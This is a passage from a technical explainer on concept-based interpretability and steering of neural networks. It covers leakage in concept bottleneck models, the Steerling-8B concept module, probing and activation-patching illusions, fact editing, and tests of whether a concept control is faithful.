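Koh and colleagues' estimates of the gains from correction are optimistic because their simulated user is never wrong or unsure. Users in Collins and colleagues' study were sometimes unsure. In the bird test, each correction also revealed something about the correct species, because it used the species' typical attributes rather than those of the individual bird.

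One result was a warning. When λ was too small, correcting the X-ray concepts made the grades slightly worse.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information about the output that the concept itself doesn't contain, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score pictures of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. None of the pictures showed a 4 or a 5, so the true labels were always "no" and could not help. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

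This happened because the scores are probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so a very low score and a fairly low score point to different digits. The first network had learned its concepts before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, so leakage doesn't require joint training.

Leakage can make a correction change the output for the wrong reason. Suppose a knee model has only one concept, spurs, and joint training has led it to score a spur at 0.6 if the joint space is normal and 0.8 if it is narrowed. Both scores mean "spur present", but f computes the grade as 10 × score − 5, which gives 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. A radiologist looking at the first case confirms the spur by setting its score to 1. This raises the grade to 5, although the scale ends at 3. She agreed with the model that a spur was present, but her correction overwrote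 the information about the joint space that the score also carried.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They trained two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the output with 100% accuracy, so the problem didn't show in the usual accuracy figures. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 was still fully accurate, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell by about 67 percentage points.

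### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure the leakage of a concept with

max(0, I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y))

Here c is the concept's true label, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the correct output. H(y) is the uncertainty about the output, and I, the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the label or the score removes. If knowing whether there is a spur removes 20% of the uncertainty about the grade, but the spur score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. Across eight datasets, models with more leakage lost more accuracy when the researchers corrected the models' concepts, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

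Leakage was higher when λ was low, and usually also when f was too simple for the task. An incomplete list of concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and this is harder to fix. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes, so training may encode clues about spread in the tumour grade score. A clinician who corrected the tumour grade would then erase those clues.

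The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should, on artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the output. But rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a good deal of information about the input.

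When the model was given a spare, unlabelled slot for a missing concept, the slot didn't reliably learn that concept. The named concepts still leaked, meaning their values carried information beyond the concepts themselves.

Newer methods reduce leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes leakage and reports that it fell from 0.208 to 0.145, which leaves about 70% of it in place. The error in the concept scores roughly halved. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept information to make it meaningless. If there is no leakage, accuracy should then fall to chance. The paper found no sign of leakage in its own model but strong leakage in a "label-free" one, which takes its concept scores from CLIP instead of from human labels. Label-free models are the cheapest kind to build, so builders should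 test them for leakage before offering users any corrections.

### Comparing image regions with examples

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents CSR, a model that shows where a concept appears in an image, which a single score for the whole image can't do. CSR stores 100 prototypes for each concept. Each prototype is a vector that represents one way the concept can look, and it is linked to a training image that a doctor can inspect. CSR computes the cosine similarity between every prototype and every patch of a new image, keeps each prototype's highest score, and computes the diagnosis from these scores.

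A doctor can reject a concept, which sets all its scores to 0. She can also draw a positive box around a region to use or a negative box around a region to ignore. CSR multiplies the similarities by 1 inside a positive box, by 0 inside a negative box and, in the study, by 0.2 everywhere else. Suppose a prototype for lung opacity matches one patch at 0.9 and another at 0.5. If the doctor draws a positive box around the second patch, the first match drops to 0.18 and the prototype's score becomes 0.5. A positive box therefore works only by lowering the scores of everything outside it.

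Huy and colleagues measured diagnostic performance by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. CSR scored 94.4 on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, compared with 94.1 for the best competing method. It led by 4.5 points on a second set of chest X-rays and by 1.6 points on skin images. The researchers also checked whether the strongest match for tuberculosis fell inside the area marked as diseased in the dataset. This happened 60.9% of the time for CSR, 55.1% for a concept bottleneck model, and at most 19.5% for methods whose prototypes have no concept names.

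A doctor then reviewed CSR's 1,400 prototypes for the tuberculosis dataset and deleted 14 that showed irrelevant features. The hit rate rose to 79.5%, while F1 fell to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suspect that shortcuts had helped the original model. Reviewing the prototypes once, before anyone uses the model, seems well worth the effort.

There is much less evidence for corrections during use. When CSR's output did not clearly favour one of two diagnoses, a medical student rejected concepts or drew boxes. Rejecting concepts raised F1 from 94.4 to 95.1, and drawing boxes raised it to 94.7. Doing both gave 94.9, and a non-expert's boxes gave 94.5. These results show that the corrections can help, but with two participants and gains of less than a point, they do not show how much the corrections would help a practising doctor.

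Leakage may also affect these models. On the tuberculosis images, an ordinary bottleneck model scored 24.5 with independent training, 60.5 with sequential training and 88.6 with joint training. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could poor concept predictions. CSR passes 1,400 continuous scores to its final layer to represent only 14 concepts, so the scores could easily carry information beyond those concepts.

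### A language model with a concept module

A model that writes about any subject needs far more concepts than the ten that are enough for a knee model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 concepts. Its training text was too large for people to label by hand, so an automated system assigned concepts to about 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In a small blind test, people rated how well possible names for a concept fitted the words most typical of it. They gave the automated names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

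The concept module comes after the last transformer layer. It splits the final activation h into three parts and passes their sum to the layer that scores possible words:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The model splits the vector h into three parts. The first, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by that concept's level of activity. The second, û, is the same kind of sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself. The third is the remainder, ε = h − k̂ − û. A word's score is the dot product of h̄ with that word's weights, so it splits into the same three parts.

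Suppose h = (3, 2) is the sum of a named-concept part k̂ = (2, 0) and two other parts, û = (0.5, 1) and ε = (0.5, 1). For a word with weights (1, 1), the score is 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5. Removing k̂ and keeping the other two parts fixed lowers the score to exactly 3. With a CAV or an SAE feature, a builder usually has to run the rest of the network to find the effect.

Unlike the bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' models, the named concepts in this module don't restrict what reaches the output. Because ε is whatever remains, the three parts always add up to h. If the module had detected no named concepts, ε would have been larger and the word would still have scored 5. Training discourages the model from relying on ε by randomly dropping some of it, but Madsen and colleagues kept ε because removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

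They report that named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score. In the example, the figure would be 70%, with named concepts supplying 40 of those points, so a high figure doesn't show that named concepts account for most of the total size.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often gave the module the labelled concepts in place of its own predictions early in training. They later phased this out, so the finished model uses its own predicted continuous scores. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in scores of this kind. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability measures, but none directly tests whether the scores carry extra information.

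### Steering with built-in directions

Steerling-8B turns a concept up by adding a multiple of the concept's learned direction to the activations in its later layers. The system adjusts the multiple so that the largest direct effect on any word's score is the same for every concept.

Subtracting a concept's direction to turn it down also raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. For a concept about academic publishing, subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore lower the scores of only the words the concept favours, in addition to subtracting the direction in the later layers.

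The steering test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either rating is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
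| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never encountering an added direction during training. They then included short phases in which they added a concept's direction and trained the model to activate that concept and produce words typical of it. In a smaller experiment that isolated these phases, they mainly improved the quality of the steered writing, which rose from 0.99 to 1.14, while the concept rating barely changed, from 1.21 to 1.24.

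Even then, steering only matched the combined score the earlier model had achieved with a description in the prompt. A slider may still be more convenient than a prompt, but these results don't show that it produces better text.

### Whether a built-in direction is faithful

Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means that a concept's stated contribution predicts the effect of changing it, while semantic faithfulness means that the concept's name accurately describes what it encodes. They claim that their design provides causal faithfulness for specified changes. This is true at the final step, because the contribution follows from simple addition.

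The design can't guarantee that a concept's name is accurate. In the paper's example, a concept called "sports" might also encode gender. Its contribution to each word would still be exact, but a user who turned it down would also change the effect of gender, which isn't in the label.

The exact calculation also doesn't cover steering, which acts in earlier layers. The model is built to use a concept's direction after the last layer, but this doesn't guarantee that the direction has an effect in earlier layers, since steering failed for a third of the concepts. After the extra training, a good response shows that the model has learned to react to an added direction, but not that it uses that direction in those layers without steering.

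The transformer layers that determine how active each concept is remain as hard to interpret as those of other language models. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. A built-in direction determines how a concept enters the final calculation, which a direction found after training can't do, but most of the question of faithfulness remains open.

### What it costs to build concepts in

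A standard bottleneck model needs concept labels for its training examples, whereas a CAV often needs only a few dozen labelled examples. However, concept labels can reduce the amount of training data a model needs. On the knee X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data performed as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Bottleneck models are most attractive where experts already record the concepts as part of their work.

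Before training a bottleneck model, a builder can check whether the list of concepts is complete. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers to predict the output from the true concept labels alone. When they removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, the best classifier's accuracy fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. If no classifier does well, the builder has to find more concepts, accept lower accuracy or let information leak. Parisini and colleagues advise against a bottleneck in that case.

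Some designs allow leakage to improve accuracy. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. On the bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little to the result.

The loss of accuracy is harder to judge for language models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module. Experiments on smaller models, with and without the module, are more informative. Madsen and colleagues conclude from them that the module reduces performance by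 a small amount that doesn't grow with scale, but they didn't train an 8-billion-parameter version without it to confirm this.

Retraining is the other large expense. Steerling-8B's main training run took about 161,000 hours of GPU time, which few builders could afford to repeat just to add a slider. For smaller networks, *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes ways to convert an existing model into a bottleneck model and to use CLIP to reduce the labelling. This is cheaper than retraining, but the builder still has to check for leakage.

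A bottleneck suits a task like grading knee arthritis, where specialists agree on a short list of signs that largely determine the answer. It suits a search tool like SMILY less well, because pathologists' needs change from case to case and they may want a concept that nobody listed in advance.

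## Why a working control may not show how the network computes

When a concept slider works, it is tempting to conclude that the network relies on the concept. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- The concept is readable: a classifier can tell from an activation whether the concept is present.
- The concept is steerable: moving the activation along the concept's direction changes the result.
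- The network uses the direction: when nobody moves anything, the output still depends on the value along it.

A concept can be readable, or even steerable, along a direction that the network doesn't use. Nicolson and colleagues therefore designed their artificial images so that a network can't classify them accurately unless it uses the right concepts. This lets the researchers know which concepts an accurate network relies on. Nobody has that ground truth for ordinary networks.

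### A network with two numbers

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and in every image both equal the amount of gland fusion. The network computes a cancer grade from x₁ alone. A classifier given only x₂ can still measure fusion perfectly, but raising only x₂ from 1 to 3 doesn't change the grade.

Suppose a search system compares images by the distance between their activations, using both numbers. The collection contains images at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the query is at (1, 1). Raising the query's x₂ by 2 moves it to (1, 3), which is 2 away from (1, 1) but only about 1.4 away from (2, 2), so the search now returns the image at (2, 2), which has more fusion. The slider works as labeled, even though the direction it changes has no influence on the grade.

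An auditor could make the opposite mistake with the same network. To test whether the grade depends on fusion, they might notice that x₂ tracks fusion, set x₂ to zero, see no change in the grade and conclude that fusion doesn't matter, even though the grade depends only on fusion.

A CAV computed from the difference in averages would point along (1, 1). Moving along it changes the grade, but only through x₁. A successful change therefore shows that at least part of the direction affects the network's output, but the rest may be irrelevant.

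### What a search slider can show

SMILY shifts the query embedding after the network has produced it. No later layer processes the shifted embedding, which is compared with other images' embeddings using a distance formula chosen by the designers. The Fused Glands slider works if images with more fusion have embeddings further along its direction. The pathologists' blind ratings are therefore good evidence that fusion can be read from the embedding, but they provide very little evidence about how the network produced that embedding.

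A working slider is weak evidence of how the network computes. If pathologists scored every image for gland fusion by hand and someone added each score to the image's embedding as a 129th number, a slider for that number would return more fused glands, probably more reliably than SMILY's does, even though the network never computed the score.

A change inside the network is more informative because the later layers have to respond to it. If changing an activation along some direction halfway through a language model alters the text, the later layers can evidently react to that direction. But ordinary inputs may still hardly vary along that direction, or the model's usual answers may not depend on it.

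### Readable but unused

A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes find properties that a network can't be using. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one simple network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 82.4% of the time for the same kind of network trained on an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs.

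Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, accuracy fell to about 61%, but it was again the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

They also invented a task in which a network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The insertion was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. A plausible explanation is that training rewards correct answers and does little to make a large network discard harmless extra information.

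In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) approached the question by removing information from BERT, an early transformer that predicts words. For each property, they trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-number network, this procedure would remove both x₁ and x₂, avoiding the auditor's mistake. The table shows how accurately the first probe identified each property, and how often BERT predicted the right word before and after the deletion.

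| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | Words correct after | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly needed information about parts of speech. Phrase boundaries could also be read from the network easily, and more accurately than by guessing, which would have been right about 59% of the time. But deleting the information about them did not hurt BERT's performance.

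That result applies to one layer and one version of the task, in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and the middle layers seemed to matter most. A network can thus use a property in earlier layers and still carry it, unused, in the final layer, where search systems usually take their embeddings.

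Deletion removes only what a linear probe can detect, and it may remove related properties along with the intended one, so Elazar and colleagues advise caution in drawing causal conclusions from it. Even so, deletion gives much better evidence that the network uses a property than a probe's accuracy does.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

A direction can also be steerable without being used. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, it computes the three numbers (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third:

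input 1 → (1, 0, 1) → 2 × 0 + 1 = 1

Only the third number carries the signal. The first follows the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Activation patching copies part of an activation from one input to another. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 to an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The first two numbers of the activation for an input of 5 add up to 5. The activation for an input of 1 is (1, 0, 1), so we raise its first two numbers equally until they also add up to 5. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

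The network now behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, although the number that normally carries the signal hasn't changed. The control used information from the first number to influence the network's behavior through the second, but the network never connects those two numbers in ordinary operation.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave the milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads output a signal about the order of the names, and that later heads use it to select the right one. A feed-forward layer between them seemed to contribute almost nothing.

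The researchers optimised a direction in that feed-forward layer so that patching it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order pushed the model towards "John". They did the same for the main activation, to which every head and feed-forward layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's average preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

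| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward layer | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, the disconnected part is whatever the layer's own weights keep from reaching the rest of the model, which includes at least three-quarters of the layer's dimensions. In the main activation, it is the part that the most important name-reading heads can't receive. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the feed-forward direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The direction in the main activation passed both checks.

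### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the method that found the directions, and they regard the effect as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations.

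Wu and colleagues' main argument returns to the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the number that carries the signal, so it should pass the test of removing the disconnected part. They calculate that it fails, because the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would strengthen their case, but rescaling weakens it. Patching along the rescaled direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5 and restores the full effect. However, the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) leaves the same remaining part after rescaling, so it passes the test too. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, though for a different reason. The network has a single output, so only one direction can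 affect it, and the test reduces every direction that has any effect to that one. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 outputs, so the test is better able to tell directions apart there.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the effect in GPT-2 was large enough to need much explanation. Patching the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the main activation. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that halves the model's preference is important even if it can't reverse the choice alone. Both points are fair, but a control that changed the output in only 4.2% of cases would work poorly.

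Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results, so the two groups agree that the main activation carries the order of the names and that the feed-forward layer carries little of it. They still disagree about how to describe the feed-forward direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that a "true" explanation is hard to define, and that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They consider such cancellation unlikely because they found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is a strong argument because random weights can't contain a learned signal.

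The risk for a builder is greatest when optimisation chooses a direction for its effect on the output, because the search will use any route that produces that effect. The difference in averages is safer. In the copying network, it points along (1, 0, 1), so it doesn't change the inactive second number.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't seem to store it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is stored in the layer where an edit can change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a university in a sentence about its country. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Separately, they used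 an editing method called ROME to rewrite one layer's weights so that the model would give a false answer.

If facts are easiest to edit where the model stores them, edits should work best in the layers where restoring the activations helps most. The correlation between edit success and the benefit of restoring activations was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8%.

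ROME's scores were so high that they left little variation to explain, averaging 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. But the finding isn't just a result of those high scores. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and location still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

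Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. They conclude that locating a fact and finding the best place to change it are different questions. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They show that in the middle layers of a larger GPT-2 model, a ROME edit is close to a change along a single direction, and that this change stops working when its disconnected part is removed. An edit can therefore activate a normally inactive pathway in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact.

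*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that some ways of locating facts are better than others. It distinguishes the components where a model looks up a fact from those that later turn the fact into an answer. Edits aimed at the lookup were more robust when the format of the question changed or when someone retrained the model to recover the old fact. This is a good reason to care about location when an edit has to last, but a successful edit still isn't evidence of where the model stores the fact.

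*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a concept is located, using edits meant to make a language model more truthful. It searched for the best change to each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads alone. Five of these single-head changes worked as well as a change to 16 heads together, but a probe couldn't accurately read truthfulness from any of those five heads. When edits to several unrelated places work equally well, success in one of them can't show that the concept is there.

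The five heads that stopped Gemma-2-2B from replying in French are somewhat better evidence. Su and colleagues chose them for what they normally write and changed only one multiplier, which leaves less room for accidental success than a free search does. To conclude that the model handles French in these heads, we would still need to know that other heads don't work as well.

### A tool or a claim about the network

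One view is that none of this should worry the user of a slider, because people should judge a tool by its results. A pathologist who turns up the Fused Glands slider can see whether the new images show fused glands, and how the network computes doesn't matter to her. If designers had to prove faithfulness first, she would lose a useful tool because it failed a standard that specialists can't fully define. Control is also possible without understanding, since ROME can change a fact without anyone knowing where the model stores it.

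The opposing view is that to label a control is to make a claim about what it represents. Nicolson and colleagues point out that naming a CAV after its examples assumes that the name describes everything the vector encodes. This assumption can fail even in models built around named concepts, because a concept's value can carry other information (leakage). A CAV's direction can also change with the layer or the examples. Users nevertheless draw conclusions from the names. One participant in the study by Labarta and colleagues said that removing a text feature and seeing the prediction corrected was "a proof for the hypothesis". Five of the eight participants mentioned limits to such conclusions without being asked, so users can avoid the mistake, but all eight were specialists.

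False beliefs of this kind do the most damage when they affect decisions beyond the case the user is looking at. For example, a company that screens job applicants might reduce the strength of a feature labelled "woman", see a few predictions improve and conclude that its model now ignores gender. If gender also reaches the output by another route, as fusion did through x₁, the model will keep discriminating and the company will have stopped looking for the problem.

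Both views are right about some uses. Lee and colleagues treat control and understanding as separate aims, and each needs its own evidence. For searching images or revising a draft, good results are enough if users can see and judge them, and it hardly matters whether the network uses the direction.

Repairs to a model that will run unsupervised are harder to justify. Test results can justify a repair only for inputs like those tested. People have better reason to expect it to work on other inputs if they know it acts on something the network uses, as was the case with the edits aimed at the lookup of facts.

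Explaining a particular decision or certifying that a model doesn't use gender involves a claim about how the network ordinarily works. Such claims need evidence from inside the network that the control is faithful to the network's computation, and good results from the control are not enough.

Designers can avoid some of this trouble by labeling a control with its visible effect. If a search slider is labeled "Show more fused glands", users can check for themselves whether it works. The label "How much the AI relies on fused glands" is a claim about the network, which a slider that only shifts the query can't support.

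## Tests of whether a control is faithful

No single test can establish that a concept control is faithful, but each of the seven below can expose a different fault. The tests that take the least work come first. A control that fails an early test usually needs repair before the later tests are worth running.

| Test | What to measure | What counts against the control | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
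| Held-out detection | How well the direction picks out the concept in new examples, including look-alikes | Scores near chance, or no better than a crude method | Whether moving along the direction has any effect |
| Baselines | The effect of random directions and of directions for other concepts | Effects as large as the control's | Whether the control has the right name |
| Blind naming | What people think the control changes when they haven't seen its label | Other names, or extra concepts | Whether the network uses the concept |
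| Several strengths | How much of the concept the results contain at each setting | Little change, or a change that reverses | What else has changed |
| Preservation | Other named properties at the same settings | Large changes in those properties | Properties nobody measured |
| Removal | The network's normal output after someone deletes the concept from its activations | No more effect than deleting random directions | Whether the deletion removed only the concept |
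| Natural examples | How the control's effects compare with those of real inputs that differ in the concept | Activations far from any real ones, or different effects on the output | Whether the real inputs differ in other ways too |

### Detecting a concept and adding it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well various methods detect concepts and how well they add them to text. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two small Gemma-2 language models. Methods that needed training examples had 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included look-alikes, which used a related word in a different sense.

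To score steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Detection scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
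| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The classifier detected concepts as well as the difference in averages did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Using the examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Detection performance on held-out examples therefore does not reliably predict whether a slider will work.

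It is also weak evidence about the network. A method that counted the words in a text scored 0.914 without using the network's activations. A builder should run a crude method like this alongside the real one, because a concept that is obvious from the input is easy to detect in almost any representation of that input.

Prompting had the best steering score by a wide margin, which isn't surprising because the models were trained to follow instructions. Anyone building a writing slider should therefore first try putting the request in the prompt. The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs because the concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features, and Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

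### Random and wrong-concept baselines

To run a baseline test, the builder repeats the procedure with other directions of the same length. Random directions are easy to beat, because most of them point where real activations hardly vary. A harder baseline is a direction fitted to the builder's examples with their labels shuffled. A direction for a related concept is harder still, and it can show whether the control is specific. In a test of this kind, SteerViT lost its advantage when it was given a description of the wrong object.

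Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained some SAEs normally and others with one part fixed at or kept near its random starting values. One version fixed the encoder, and another fixed the decoder's directions. In a third, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

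The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on making targeted edits to a language model.

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times its length, which is plenty to represent a concept. Even so, high scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE has found the network's own features.

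A simulation supports this conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

### Blind naming

In a blind naming test, people compare results from before and after a slider is moved and describe what differs. They shouldn't know the slider's label or, as in SMILY's blind ratings, which set of results came from the slider. Free descriptions are the most informative because they can reveal extra concepts that the slider affects. If raters choose from a list, it should include likely mistakes, such as "brown surfaces" for a rust slider.

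The test matters most for SAE features, which are named only after training. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans, including coffee beans, so turning it up only sometimes produced more references to coffee.

A wrong label can also make a useful direction look useless. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the poor SAE results in AxBench with better labels. They matched SAE features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange forum posts, and kept the 50 best matches for steering. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

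This is good evidence that labels caused part of the original problem. But keeping the best matches also selects the concepts that an SAE represents well, so the result doesn't show that a user could ask for any concept and get a working slider. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a finished product.

The language model acting as judge also gave a concept score of 0 to some texts that plainly contained the requested topic. People should therefore check a sample of any automatic judge's ratings.

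### Target change and preservation

Bhalla and colleagues judged interpretability methods by changing a concept inside a language model and checking whether the text changed to match. They steered four models towards ten topics, including coffee, chess and New York, using 210 open-ended prompts. A response counted as a success if it mentioned the topic. Since α means different things in different methods, they measured strength by how far the activation h moved relative to its length:

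‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Linear classifiers identified the topics of held-out texts with 100% accuracy, but steering the models with them took much larger changes than steering with the best methods, called lenses. Lenses take their directions from the weights the model uses to score words. They succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. Prompting combined success and coherence better than any of these methods.

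Success and coherence need separate scores. At one high setting, a model wrote that its favourite song was "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and kept repeating the word, which counts as a success for the concept "yoga" even though the text is incoherent. Another language model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with people's blind ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods moved the activations. SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits, even when both successfully introduced the same topic. We therefore can't tell from success alone which direction, if either, the network uses.

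When the target changes steadily with strength, users can predict what a slider will do. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that, in a model that describes images, the effect grew in proportion to strength.

Controls can be compared fairly on how well they preserve unrelated concepts only when they have the same effect on the target. Otherwise, the control with the weakest effect would appear to preserve the most. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) sets each method to the strength at which it steers successfully 40% of the time, then asks the model about unrelated concepts before and after steering.

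A preservation test should include inputs that already have the target concept and inputs that merely resemble the original one. *MidSteer* (2026) gives an example in which several methods all made an image generator draw motorcycles when someone asked for horses, but two of them failed when someone asked for a motorcycle. One of those two also failed on cows and made larger changes to dogs.

### Removing a concept

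The participants Labarta and colleagues interviewed tested features on an image in two ways. Turning a feature down tests whether the network needs it for a prediction, and turning one up tests whether it is enough to produce the prediction. To find out what the network relies on in general, a builder has to remove the feature across many inputs and compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

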